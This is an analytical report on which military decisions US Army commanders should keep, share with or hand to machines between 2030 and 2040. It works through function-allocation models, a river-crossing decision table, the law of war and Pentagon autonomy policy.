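# Human and Machine Decision-Making in Warfare, 2030 to 2040: Which Military Functions Stay with Commanders

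## The question and its terms

Armies already use software to sort intelligence, plan supply and suggest targets, and they send drones and ground robots to scout and strike. As the machines improve, every army has to settle which decisions its commanders and their staffs will keep, which they will make with a machine's help, and which they will hand over. In late 2023 General James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, which designed the US Army's future forces, gave this question to five officers at the Army War College, the Army's school for senior officers, to research for the period 2030 to 2040. *Beyond DOTMLPF-P* (Frazier, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives the part relevant to this report: "What functions will likely remain human/CDR-centric, aided by machines?" CDR means commander, and DOTMLPF-P is the Army's checklist for building a force, which runs from doctrine and organisation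 to facilities and policy.

A year earlier, Rainey had asked another War College team which uses of "human-machine teaming" would be feasible, militarily relevant and ethically acceptable through 2040. Adams, Shuford and colleagues (2023) answered in *Human-Machine Teaming 2030-2040*. The later team helped word its question, since its terms of reference called for the officers to develop it in conversation with Rainey. Both teams expected machines to change every military function.

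Rainey had already given part of an answer in public. Rainey said the Army wanted to free its people for what only they can do, such as making ethical decisions in combat: "We're never going to offload that on a robot." In the same remarks, which Army Times reported in October 2023, Rainey argued that an army crossing a river should send machines into danger first, rather than discover the enemy by sending soldiers out on the assault bridge. Other leaders of the command similarly expected autonomous equipment everywhere by 2040 but thought it unlikely to replace entire formations, according to AUSA's *Army of 2040 Still Requires Humans* (2023).

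The question's wording creates two difficulties. "Will likely remain" calls for a forecast, but an army also needs to know which functions ought to remain, and the answers may differ. People may keep a job out of habit when a machine does it better, or lose one they should have kept because an enemy's speed forces them out. The phrase "human/CDR" also groups all human decisions with those of commanders, although a sergeant can pick a target without a commander taking part.

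### Why an army has to decide early

Equipment takes the longest. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, puts the average time for the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes to deliver a capability at more than 12 years. At that pace, a programme that starts in 2027 would deliver in 2039 or later. The Pentagon has a faster route, meant to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. Lieutenant General Robert Rasch, who ran the Army's office for rapid development, told Army Times that complete formations of soldiers and robots might exist by 2030 but would more likely come between 2035 and 2040.

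Doctrine, the official guidance on how the Army fights, also changes slowly. According to Stenson (2026), in *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*, writing it takes years, and AI tools have so far shortened that time only slightly. Drone doctrine is a partial exception. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Army Rewrites Drone Doctrine Force-Wide as “Drone Dominance” Becomes Priority* describes manuals in continuous revision, with new lower-level publications forcing writers to reopen the higher ones. A technique for flying or shooting down a small drone is easier to revise quickly than a rule about who may order an attack, on which the rest of the manuals depend.

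The Department of Defense aims to promote officers to major after about 10 years of service, to lieutenant colonel after 16 and to colonel after 22. The colonels of 2040 therefore joined around 2018 and are forming their habits of command now. Learning to operate the machines takes much less time. *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) reports that soldiers in the Army's first experimental robotics platoon could operate all the equipment after a week and had mastered it after about two.

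Software does not follow any of these timetables. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) announced in July 2026 that Next Generation Command and Control, a system that lets every level from the soldier to the corps run AI tools on shared data, was ready to spread across the force. If an army fields such a system before settling who decides what, whoever designed the screens will settle it instead. The Army closed Rainey's own headquarters in October 2025 and, as Breaking Defense's *Army sunsets Futures Command, activates Transformation, Training Command* (2025) reported, merged it with the command responsible for training and doctrine.

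### Command, control and the six functions

The difference between command and control matters for machines. *Mission Command* (2019), a U.S. Army manual, defines command as the authority that a commander lawfully holds over subordinates through rank or assignment, together with responsibility for the result. Command belongs to an individual, never to a headquarters. Control is the directing and monitoring of forces so that they carry out the commander's decisions. *Mission Command* describes command as more of an art and control as more of a science, because control deals largely with things that a staff can measure, such as march speeds and fuel consumption.

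That suggests machines will take on control functions sooner than command functions. This is only a first guess, because choosing how tightly to control a unit is itself a command decision. Commanders who delegate authority always remain responsible for how it is used.

The Army sorts its work into six warfighting functions, including command and control. Each is a group of tasks and systems with a common purpose. Rainey's river crossing illustrates all six if we imagine a brigade of a few thousand soldiers crossing with an enemy on the far bank.

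| Warfighting function | A decision in the river crossing |
|---|---|
| Command and control | When to start, and whether to call it off |
| Intelligence | Whether the vehicles on the far bank are real or decoys |
| Movement and manoeuvre | Which of two sites to bridge |
| Fires (artillery, rockets and other attack from a distance) | Which enemy position to strike first |
| Protection | Which of the drones over the bridge to shoot down |
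| Sustainment (supply, repair, medical care) | Whether the wounded or the fuel trucks use the bridge next |

A function is human-centred when a person makes the deciding judgement, however much machines help. It is machine-aided when machines do much of the sensing, analysis or action and a person directs, approves or supervises. Machines help in both cases, so the classification depends on where the deciding judgement lies.

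Human-machine integration is the umbrella term. Young and Winstead use it for formations that mix soldiers with robotic vehicles. More broadly, it means combining people, software and robots in one unit or headquarters so that they share its work. The term can describe opposite aims. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (2024) contrasts designs that help people command better with designs that replace soldiers in the command system. The earlier War College question used the word "teaming". Chaplain (Colonel) Timothy Mallard, whom Frazier and colleagues interviewed, called teaming a fallacy, arguing that only moral equals can form a team.

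### Mission command

Under mission command, the US Army's approach to command and control, commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave them to decide how. They do this because no commander has the knowledge or time to make every decision in a battle, and a lieutenant at the riverbank can often see things the general can't. The Army traces the idea to nineteenth-century Prussia, but its manual also includes an American example, Ulysses Grant's letter to William Sherman of April 1864. Grant told Sherman to break up the Confederate army opposite him and damage the enemy's war resources, but declined to lay down a plan, preferring to "leave you free to execute it in your own way".

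Such an army coordinates through the commander's intent, a statement of an operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants. Subordinates use it to decide what to do when the plan no longer fits. Commanders write it themselves, keep it to about a paragraph, and word it so that soldiers two levels down can remember it. If the radios fail and an opportunity appears, a subordinate who can act on it within the intent has a duty to depart from orders.

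This freedom varies with the task. According to the manual, operations such as river crossings may need tight central control because many units have to act together in a short time, while operations such as a pursuit leave wide room for initiative. The same function may therefore need to be divided differently from one operation to the next, both between ranks and between people and machines.

### The person and the loop

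Engineers and lawyers describe a person's role in a machine's action in terms of a loop, the cycle in which the machine senses, chooses and acts. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. Adams and colleagues cite the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, the software the Army uses to direct its guns. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a supervisor stops it. The Patriot air-defence missile system can operate this way. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and no one can intervene while it does. Fully autonomous lethal weapons are the usual example.

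Mallard, a chaplain, rejects the last category, arguing that even an unsupervised machine on the battlefield carries its programmer's values and so is never truly out of the loop. This is a serious point about blame, but if no weapon can be out of the loop, the term no longer distinguishes one weapon from another. In the narrower sense, a weapon is out of the loop if nobody can intervene while it is acting.

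Each of the three positions describes a person's role in a single action, so a soldier may be in the loop when a drone takes off and out of it when the drone dives. The positions also don't account for how much the person knows or how long they have to decide. Someone with two seconds and a blurred picture counts as "in the loop" just as much as someone with an hour and a full staff.

### How a machine shapes a decision it does not make

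An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that analyses, ranks or recommends but does not act. Public debate has mostly concerned the weapons, as has the Pentagon's directive, which calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgement. An article in E-International Relations (2022) argues for closer scrutiny of the software. On this view, a decision is the output of a process, so whoever changes the process changes the decision.

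In a hypothetical strike at a river, drones, radars and radio intercepts detect forty vehicles on the far bank, and the brigade's rockets can hit only one of them before the bridging starts. Software scores all forty and displays three. The top one is listed as an air-defence radar, with 90 per cent confidence. An intelligence officer looks at the image and agrees. The commander holds engagement authority, which is the right to order or permit an attack on a particular target. With four minutes to decide, the commander reads the summary and orders the strike.

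The software neither fired a weapon nor authorised an attack, and a human was in the loop throughout. Yet the commander never considered thirty-seven of the forty vehicles. A programmer, perhaps years earlier, had chosen weights that ranked a radar above a mortar battery. If the "radar" was a civilian lorry with a mast, the error was already on the screen before the commander started work.

Commanders can lose control of timing in the same way. Army planners identify decision points, moments when they expect the commander to choose between courses of action. Each course of action is a worked-out option with its own forces, timing and risks. If software monitors incoming reports for signs that a decision point has arrived, it influences both what the commander decides about and when.

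Staffs have always filtered what commanders see. A human intelligence section would also have shown the commander three vehicles out of forty, and nobody would have said that it had taken over command, so filtering alone cannot be the objection. The harder questions are whether the commander can question the filter as he would question a captain, and whether the same error now turns up in every headquarters that runs the same program. One can at least imagine a good arrangement. In a vignette in War on the Rocks, algorithms suggest where to engage the enemy, while platoon leaders refine the suggestions and give the orders. Testing is needed to show whether real officers under pressure would refine the suggestions or merely accept them.

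### Eight questions for an assessment

Rainey's single question therefore has to become several. An assessment of any military function must answer these eight.

1. Which decisions make up the function? "Fires" includes finding a target, confirming what it is, choosing a weapon and permitting the attack, and the answer may differ for each.
2. Which of them do law or policy reserve for people? For these a machine can be at most a helper, and only its help needs testing.
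3. Which should a person keep even if a machine does them better? Rainey's remark about ethical decisions belongs here, and no test score could refute it.
4. How well does the machine do the rest, and against what human baseline? A rested team of experts is one baseline, and a staff on its third night without sleep is another.
5. Does human review catch the machine's errors? Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, can turn a reviewer into a delay with a signature.
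6. Are there time, radio links and attention enough for a person to decide? An operator who can supervise one drone may be no use with thirty.
7. Who answers for the result, and what happens when the system fails? The commander remains responsible under Army doctrine, but that does not tell a staff how to carry on when the screens go dark.
8. What will change by 2030 and by 2040, and how sure can we be? Frazier and colleagues tied their forecasting words to numbers, so that "highly likely" means 71 to 85 per cent. A forecast in that form gives later readers something to check.

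## Breaking a military function into decisions

An army cannot sensibly give all of fires to a machine or keep all of it for a person, because the right choice differs from step to step. Guided rockets already steer themselves on the way down, but hardly anyone proposes giving machines the same control over permission to attack. An officer who calls fires human-centred and another who calls it machine-aided may agree about every step and only be thinking of different ones.

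Intelligence also covers tasks so different that skill at one is no evidence of skill at another. For example, it includes both sorting ten thousand radio intercepts by frequency and judging whether the enemy commander means to counter-attack.

Engineers call the division of such work between people and machines "function allocation". They have argued for more than seventy years about how to do it, and an assessor can use something from each of their methods.

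### Comparing people with machines

The oldest method comes from ten psychologists who advised the US board planning the country's future air-traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, edited by Paul Fitts (1951), compares people with the machines of the day in two short lists. The group thought people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from cases to a general rule), and exercising judgement. It thought machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing something briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including calculation), and doing many things at once.

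To use the lists, an assessor names the ability that a task demands and gives the task to the human or the machine, whichever has more of that ability. Keeping a floating bridge in line against the current takes fast, smooth, tireless correction, so the assessor gives that task to a machine. A person gets the task of working out why the enemy has left one stretch of riverbank undefended.

The Fitts list becomes outdated as machines surpass people at more tasks. Fitts's group warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build. In 1951 no machine could reason inductively, but machine learning now does. De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, but acknowledge that computers could already recognise faces better than people under some conditions. An assessor who applied the 1951 list today would assign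 image recognition to soldiers, even when they were tired.

Fitts himself saw a deeper problem in 1962 and called the list-making "trivial and somewhat misleading". Once psychologists understand how a person performs a function well enough to model it, engineers can in principle build a machine to perform it. The human column then contains only the functions that nobody has yet explained, and the lack of an explanation is a poor reason to leave a function with a commander.

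The rest of the group's advice has held up better. They argued that people who watch a machine for hours grow bored and inattentive, and that nobody can take over sensibly in an emergency without having followed the situation just before it. They preferred to have machines monitor people, as on the railways, where men kept the traffic moving and automatic equipment guarded against collisions. If they were right, a human on the loop is a weak safeguard when the machine usually works. They called their view a hypothesis and wanted researchers to test it in power plants and military lookout posts.

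### Ten levels of automation

A list puts each task wholly on one side or the other. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying underwater vehicles that an operator controls from a distance, where person and computer share the same task in varying proportions. They described ten degrees of sharing. Later writers have tidied the wording, but in substance the levels are these:

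1. The person decides and acts without the computer's help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
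10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

An assessor finds the level that describes how a system works, or how it should work. The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are a coarser version of the same scale. A human in the loop means level 5 or below, a human on the loop means level 6, and from level 7 upwards nobody can stop the action before it happens. Levels 2 and 4 both count as "in the loop" because nothing happens until the officer decides, but the officer sees all the options at level 2 and only one at level 4.

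The scale provides no basis for choosing one level over another. It also tempts people to rate whole vehicles, even though a single vehicle's functions can have different levels. A scout drone, for example, might fly itself home when its radio fails (level 7) but need approval before it drops a grenade (level 5).

Army writers still produce ladders with this fault. Major Andrew Storey's *What is HMI?* sorts human-machine integration into reinforcement (a cannon throws a charge farther than an arm can), substitution (a robot takes the soldier's place beside a bomb), augmentation (a person directs a machine without steering it) and replacement, which remains hypothetical. It uses a surveillance drone that follows set waypoints both as an example of substitution and as the threshold of augmentation. Storey wants the stages mainly to help planners judge how much autonomy and investment a formation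 needs. A rough ladder may be good enough for that, but a brigade can't use it to work out who decides what.

### A separate level for each stage

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. The designer sets a level of automation for each stage, then considers how the combination will affect people's workload, grasp of the situation, skills, and tendency to trust the machine too much. If those effects are acceptable, the designer considers how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be, and adjusts the levels again.

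Under the model, the rocket strike on the far bank has a different level at each of the four stages, and machines do most of the work at every stage except deciding. The drones choose their own search pattern, which is a high level for gathering. Software narrows forty vehicles to three, which is roughly level 3 for analysis. The commander picks one and orders the strike, so the level for deciding is low. In the final stage, action, the rocket guides itself and nobody can call it back.

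Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, similarly separates what the machine does from what the operator judges in three imagined missions. When jamming cuts off a pair of strike aircraft, their software fuses sensor data and the missile refines its approach and aim point, while the pilots weigh fuel, threat and risk to bystanders and decide whether to continue. In an attack on air defences, an uncrewed aircraft recommends a new formation, and the mission commander sets limits within which it may make small manoeuvres by itself. In a sea patrol, a surveillance drone reorders its sensor tasks when hostile ships appear, and a person decides whether to call for a strike.

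Visser concludes that the operator remains the decision-maker in all three missions. This is hard to accept fully for the sea patrol, because pointing a sensor at one ship means turning it away from another, and the commander can judge only the ships the sensor covered. The missions are also hypothetical, and the machines work in all of them.

This is a weakness of the four stages generally. The line between analysing and deciding is thin, as the shortlist of three vehicles showed. The psychology is also in doubt. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a review of the evidence by the engineer David Kaber, agreed that models built on how one person processes information may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They described a "frustrating discrepancy" between what such models predict and what observers find.

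### The case against lists and levels

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, propose that we stop asking which tasks should go to people and which to machines. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argue that transferring a task from a person to a machine always changes other things too, because people adapt their skills and routines to the machine.

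Suppose software takes over sorting real vehicles from decoys. The analyst who used to do this now checks the software, which takes a different skill, knowing which decoys fool it. After a year without sorting vehicles by eye, the analyst may also have become worse at it. The assessor's decision to use software has therefore changed the strengths and weaknesses it was based on. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made a related point about industrial plants, that automation may enlarge the problems with the human operator, especially where designers leave that operator responsible for abnormal conditions. Dekker and Woods would have designers ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?"

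In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, urged the department to stop trying to define levels of autonomy and to identify which cognitive functions it delegates to the person and which to the computer. The Board argued that levels focus designers on the computer when they should be thinking about how it works with its operator. Levels also wrongly suggest that a vehicle can operate at one level for a whole mission. The Board thought the right division of functions may vary with the phase of the mission and the rank of the headquarters.

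Defenders of the list reply that somebody has to write the specification. De Winter and Dodou cite Gavan Lintern, who argued that people who want to work with engineers cannot abandon the question of who does what. They also cite Sheridan, who pointed out that advocates of human-machine cooperation had yet to define it in usable terms. De Winter and Dodou add that theories of cooperation are hard to disprove by experiment and do not help a designer decide whether to automate a given function. They defend the 1951 list as a simple, general scientific theory that captures the main regularity of automation, which is that people automate what machines do better.

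The point about specifications is good, but the defence of the list as a theory is less useful to an army, because explaining which jobs people have already given to machines does not show which to hand over next. The defence also relied, in 2011, on humans being better than machines at improvising and keeping track of the bigger picture, and that lead has narrowed since.

Levels are more useful than the Board's advice implies. Its objection is strong against rating a vehicle, but much weaker against rating one decision at one moment. A contract for an air-defence system has to state whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless someone stops it, and "level 5" or "level 6" states this clearly.

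### Interdependence analysis

*Coactive Design* (Matthew Johnson and colleagues, 2014) sets out a procedure that engineers can follow to work out how humans and machines can work together. The designer breaks a task into steps and lists what each step requires. For each possible performer, human or machine, the designer records whether it can do the step alone, can do it but not reliably, can only contribute, or cannot do it at all. Unlike older methods, the procedure also has the designer rate how every other team member could support the performer. Its help could make the step faster or more reliable, could be essential, or could be impossible. Wherever support matters, the designer works out what the partners must be able to observe and predict about each other, and what they must be able to direct each other to do.

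Software can classify all forty vehicles on the far bank in seconds, but not reliably, since its training data may not include this kind of decoy. An analyst is slower but can support the software, for instance by noticing that nobody has walked up to one of the "tanks" all day. To support it well, the analyst needs to see which features led to the software's answer, know the conditions in which it tends to fail, and be able to send a drone back for another look. Comparing how well people and machines recognise tanks would not reveal that the analyst needs to be able to send the drone back.

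This kind of table takes a lot of work to build, because each step needs a row and each possible team needs its own set of columns. A small robotics team can manage that, but a brigade staff can't do it for everything it does. The ratings are opinions until someone tests them. The table also shows who can do a step and who can help, but not who has the right to decide.

Much recent work allows the division of tasks between humans and machines to change during an operation. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) builds on a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues, which concluded that allocation is essentially a choice among options with different drawbacks, including effects on people's jobs and on trust. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, by US Army researchers, draws on a scheme in which the right partnership depends on the complexity of the task, the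 time available and the certainty of the information. Because these all change in battle, and the technology is changing too, the paper argues that it is difficult or even inappropriate to specify one type of partnership in advance.

They also imagine a sergeant's career in such a headquarters. The sergeant first compares the machine's interpretation of images and audio with the data, later checks that machine-made courses of action fit the mission's intent, and finally adjusts them by speaking, sketching or marking part of a plan "bad". This supports Dekker and Woods, because comparing people and machines at today's staff tasks would not have predicted those jobs.

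### Twelve decisions in a river crossing

A workable list of a brigade's decisions can start from the decision support matrix that US planners already prepare. E-International Relations describes it as essentially a spreadsheet of important events, assets and areas, with the commander's likely decisions built in. The matrix covers only the decisions that planners expect to put to the commander, so the assessor has to add those that sergeants, operators and software make on their own.

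How finely to divide a function is a matter of judgement, but two parts of an entry should be separated if they would get different answers about time, reversibility, information or harm. "Strike the far bank", for example, should be split into choosing targets and permitting the attack. A poor choice of target mainly endangers the soldiers who then cross under fire, whereas a wrongly permitted attack may kill civilians.

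The brigade below is imaginary and its times are illustrative. A real staff would replace them with its own.

| Decision | Stage | Time available | Can the brigade undo an error? | Information needed | Who may suffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Where to send the scout drones first | Gathering | 2 hours | Yes, at the cost of time | Maps, likely enemy positions, drones on hand | Soldiers who later cross where nobody looked |
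| 2. Whether the far-bank vehicles are real or decoys | Analysing | 30 minutes | Yes, until someone acts on it | Images, radar returns, radio intercepts, signs of crews | Crossing troops; civilians near a misread vehicle |
| 3. Which of two sites to bridge | Deciding | 6 hours | Only until the bridging equipment moves | Banks, current, roads, enemy positions | The whole brigade |
| 4. When to start | Deciding | 1 hour | Yes, until the first boats leave | Readiness, weather, neighbouring units' timing | The brigade and units relying on it |
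| 5. Which enemy position to strike first | Deciding | 4 minutes | No, once the rocket has gone | Results of 2, range, threat to the bridge | Soldiers exposed to the positions left standing |
| 6. Whether to permit that strike | Deciding | The same 4 minutes | No | Who is near the target, weapon effects, military value | Civilians; enemy soldiers |
| 7. How to shift the smoke screen as the wind changes | Acting | 2 minutes | Usually | Wind, smoke density, position of the boats | Soldiers on the water |
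| 8. Which drone over the bridge to shoot down first | Deciding | 10 seconds | No | Tracks, speed, whether any drone is friendly | Soldiers on the bridge; friendly aircrew |
| 9. How to hold the floating bridge in line | Acting | Seconds, continuously | Yes, if caught early | Current, load, strain on the anchors | Anyone on the bridge |
| 10. Whether ambulances or fuel trucks cross next | Deciding | 10 minutes | Not for a patient who dies waiting | Condition of the wounded, fuel left in the tanks | The wounded; crews who run dry |
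| 11. Whether a damaged bridge can reopen | Analysing | 15 minutes | Not after a collapse | Inspection, load limits, weight of waiting vehicles | The next crews to cross |
| 12. Whether to call the crossing off | Deciding | 20 minutes | Partly; troops already across may be stranded | Losses, enemy reserves, state of the bridge | Troops on the far bank |

The fires function includes at least four decisions, from how to search for targets to whether to permit a strike, and a brigade could reasonably treat each one differently. The decisions involved in carrying out a task, laying smoke and holding a bridge, look like early candidates for machines. They need constant small adjustments, and the brigade can usually correct an error if somebody notices it in time.

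The decision in entry 10 may leave a wounded soldier to die so that a tank company can keep moving. It is easier to misjudge because it belongs to sustainment and looks like a queueing problem, which software handles well. An assessor who labelled all of sustainment "machine-aided" would hand that decision to software without noticing.

The time available for a decision and its irreversibility often favor different decision-makers. The brigade cannot take back a shot at a drone, which favors a person, but it has only ten seconds to fire, which favors a machine. The number of such decisions one operator can make has to be calculated and tested in trials. Calling off the crossing also has lasting consequences, but the commander has twenty minutes to decide and can use them to question the staff.

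Some entries also depend on earlier ones. A mistake about a decoy does no harm for half an hour, but it cannot be undone once someone fires because of it. The assessor should mark which decisions depend on which. Otherwise, a machine with a seemingly harmless job in entry 2 will in effect choose the target in entry 5. The staff can then add who holds the authority for each entry.

The answers can also change during the operation. If enemy guns start hitting the chosen site, the six hours for entry 3 may shrink to ten minutes, and the division of work made during planning will no longer fit. The list should note beside such entries which event would reopen the question and who decides in the meantime.

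## What law and policy reserve for people

Before a staff tests how well software makes any of the twelve decisions at the river, it has to find out which ones law and policy allow it to delegate. Some limits come from treaties that bind an army regardless of who governs the country, and others come from a Pentagon directive that a senior official can reissue with a signature. A plan that runs to 2040 has to distinguish between them because the treaty rules on attacks have hardly changed since 1977, while the United States began rewriting its policy on AI in targeting in 2026.

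### What an attacker owes to civilians

The main rules are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on protecting the victims of war. Britain, China and Russia have joined it. The United States has not, but it accepts the core duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution as customary law that binds every state.

Distinction means attacking only enemy fighters, military objects, and civilians who are taking part in the fighting. Soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight must not be attacked. Applying this rule is harder for a machine than telling a tank from a lorry, because the software may fail to distinguish a tank with a white cloth tied to its barrel to signal surrender from any other tank.

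Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" the attacker anticipates. Software can estimate how many people are in a building. The military advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on what the commander is trying to do at that moment. For example, destroying a radar on the far side of a river is worth a lot while a brigade needs helicopters overhead to cross, but very little once the commander has called off the crossing.

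The duty of precaution falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low. If two targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians less. They must warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a commander with four minutes to decide is not required to check as much as one with four hours.

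States must also check that a new weapon is lawful before they use it. The Pentagon does this under its own rules and has been trying to speed it up. In a memorandum signed in September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of the lawyers receiving the information they need, according to Executive Gov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

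### A decision for each attack, or responsibility for the system

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that the legal duties fall on people. The US government has argued in UN talks that the law binds people and does not require a weapon to make legal judgements. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the Geneva Conventions, also holds that people must make these judgements and cannot pass them to a machine. The disagreement is about what people must decide and when they must decide it.

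Many campaigners want meaningful human control over each attack. On the looser view, a person must judge that the system would behave lawfully in the place and for the length of time it will be used, and must answer for the decision to use it.

The treaty defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, but sets no limit on their size, so its wording does not settle what counts as a single attack. A commander might send twenty armed drones into a valley with orders to destroy any rocket launcher they find in the next six hours. If releasing the drones is one attack, the commander has made the necessary judgement. But if each strike on a launcher is a separate attack, nobody has made that judgement for the individual strikes, for example by checking whether a launcher is beside a bus full of evacuees.

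Defenders of the looser view can cite precedent. Armies have long shelled woods without picking out each soldier in them, and some ships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. Several states, including Britain, declared on joining the Protocol that they would measure military advantage over an attack as a whole, not over its separate parts. Defenders can also argue that if software recognises launchers more reliably than a tired operator does, a rule that sends every strike through the operator could kill more civilians.

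The reply is that in the older cases very little can change between the decision and the impact. A shell lands within a minute or two, and almost nothing except a missile approaches a warship at a missile's speed. Over six hours, however, farmers may return to the valley and launcher crews may surrender. The duty to suspend an attack when a mistake becomes apparent is also of little use if nobody is watching.

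That is a good argument against the six-hour hunt, but it does not show that a person must approve every shot. On either view, the test is whether the person who released the weapon could reasonably foresee what it would hit. This depends on how long the weapon searches, over what area, for which kinds of target, and how predictably it behaves. A staff can write limits on all four into an order. Both views require the commander to judge the single-rocket strike at the river, but they disagree about the twenty drones, and states have not agreed which view is right.

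### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or set a general requirement for a human in the loop. A weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself can comply if people exercised enough judgement in deciding where, when and against what to release it.

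Some of the detailed requirements are firmer. The weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to see its status and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile sent against a particular formation of enemy tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, but one programmed to find and destroy any tank of a given model is autonomous, because a model of tank does not count as a specific group. The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank the ones the operator selects.

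An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice. Before formal development, the Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check that the design allows for appropriate human judgement, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and has a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the acquisition chief replaces the research chief as a reviewer. By then, testing must have shown that the weapon works as designed, and the developers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets requires a new review.

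The exemptions from senior review are wide. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and engage only equipment, not people. The exemptions also cover supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and robots, and devices such as jammers that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

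The directive also excludes cyber tools, mines, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion matters most for headquarters. Software on a staff officer's laptop that cuts forty vehicles to a shortlist of three is not a weapon system, so the directive does not cover it, however strongly it influences the strike.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. It cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review in the policy's first seven years. It also reported that when campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. Outsiders can't tell whether the review stops bad weapons, deters the military services from proposing them, or rarely applies.

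### The new targeting doctrine

The US services follow a common doctrine for deciding what to fire at. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg disclosed its contents in a June article carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes an expected move from today's practice, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

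The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This statement about current practice need not contradict the doctrine, because the chapter concerned the future. The doctrine also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide any.

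"Human monitoring" could mean that the monitor has time to stop the machine, which is a human on the loop, or level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. It could also mean that the monitor only sees what the machine has already done, which is level 7. Directive 3000.09 allows both, subject to review. The doctrine therefore grants no new legal permission, but people who design headquarters and train staffs can use it to see what to prepare for.

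### The June memorandum and the 90-day deadline

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, signed on 5 June 2026, President Trump told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. He gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the memorandum's demand for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That wording covers both a drone that needs permission for every shot and one that hunts targets for six hours on a colonel's order.

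Commentators have read the memorandum in opposite ways. According to Mondaq's legal summary, the update could radically change the American approach. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) treats the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as signs of greater caution.

The deadline was 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The press does not appear to have reported a new directive by early December, but the department may have finished one without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 text is still the one to use for now, though anyone relying on it should first check for a newer version.

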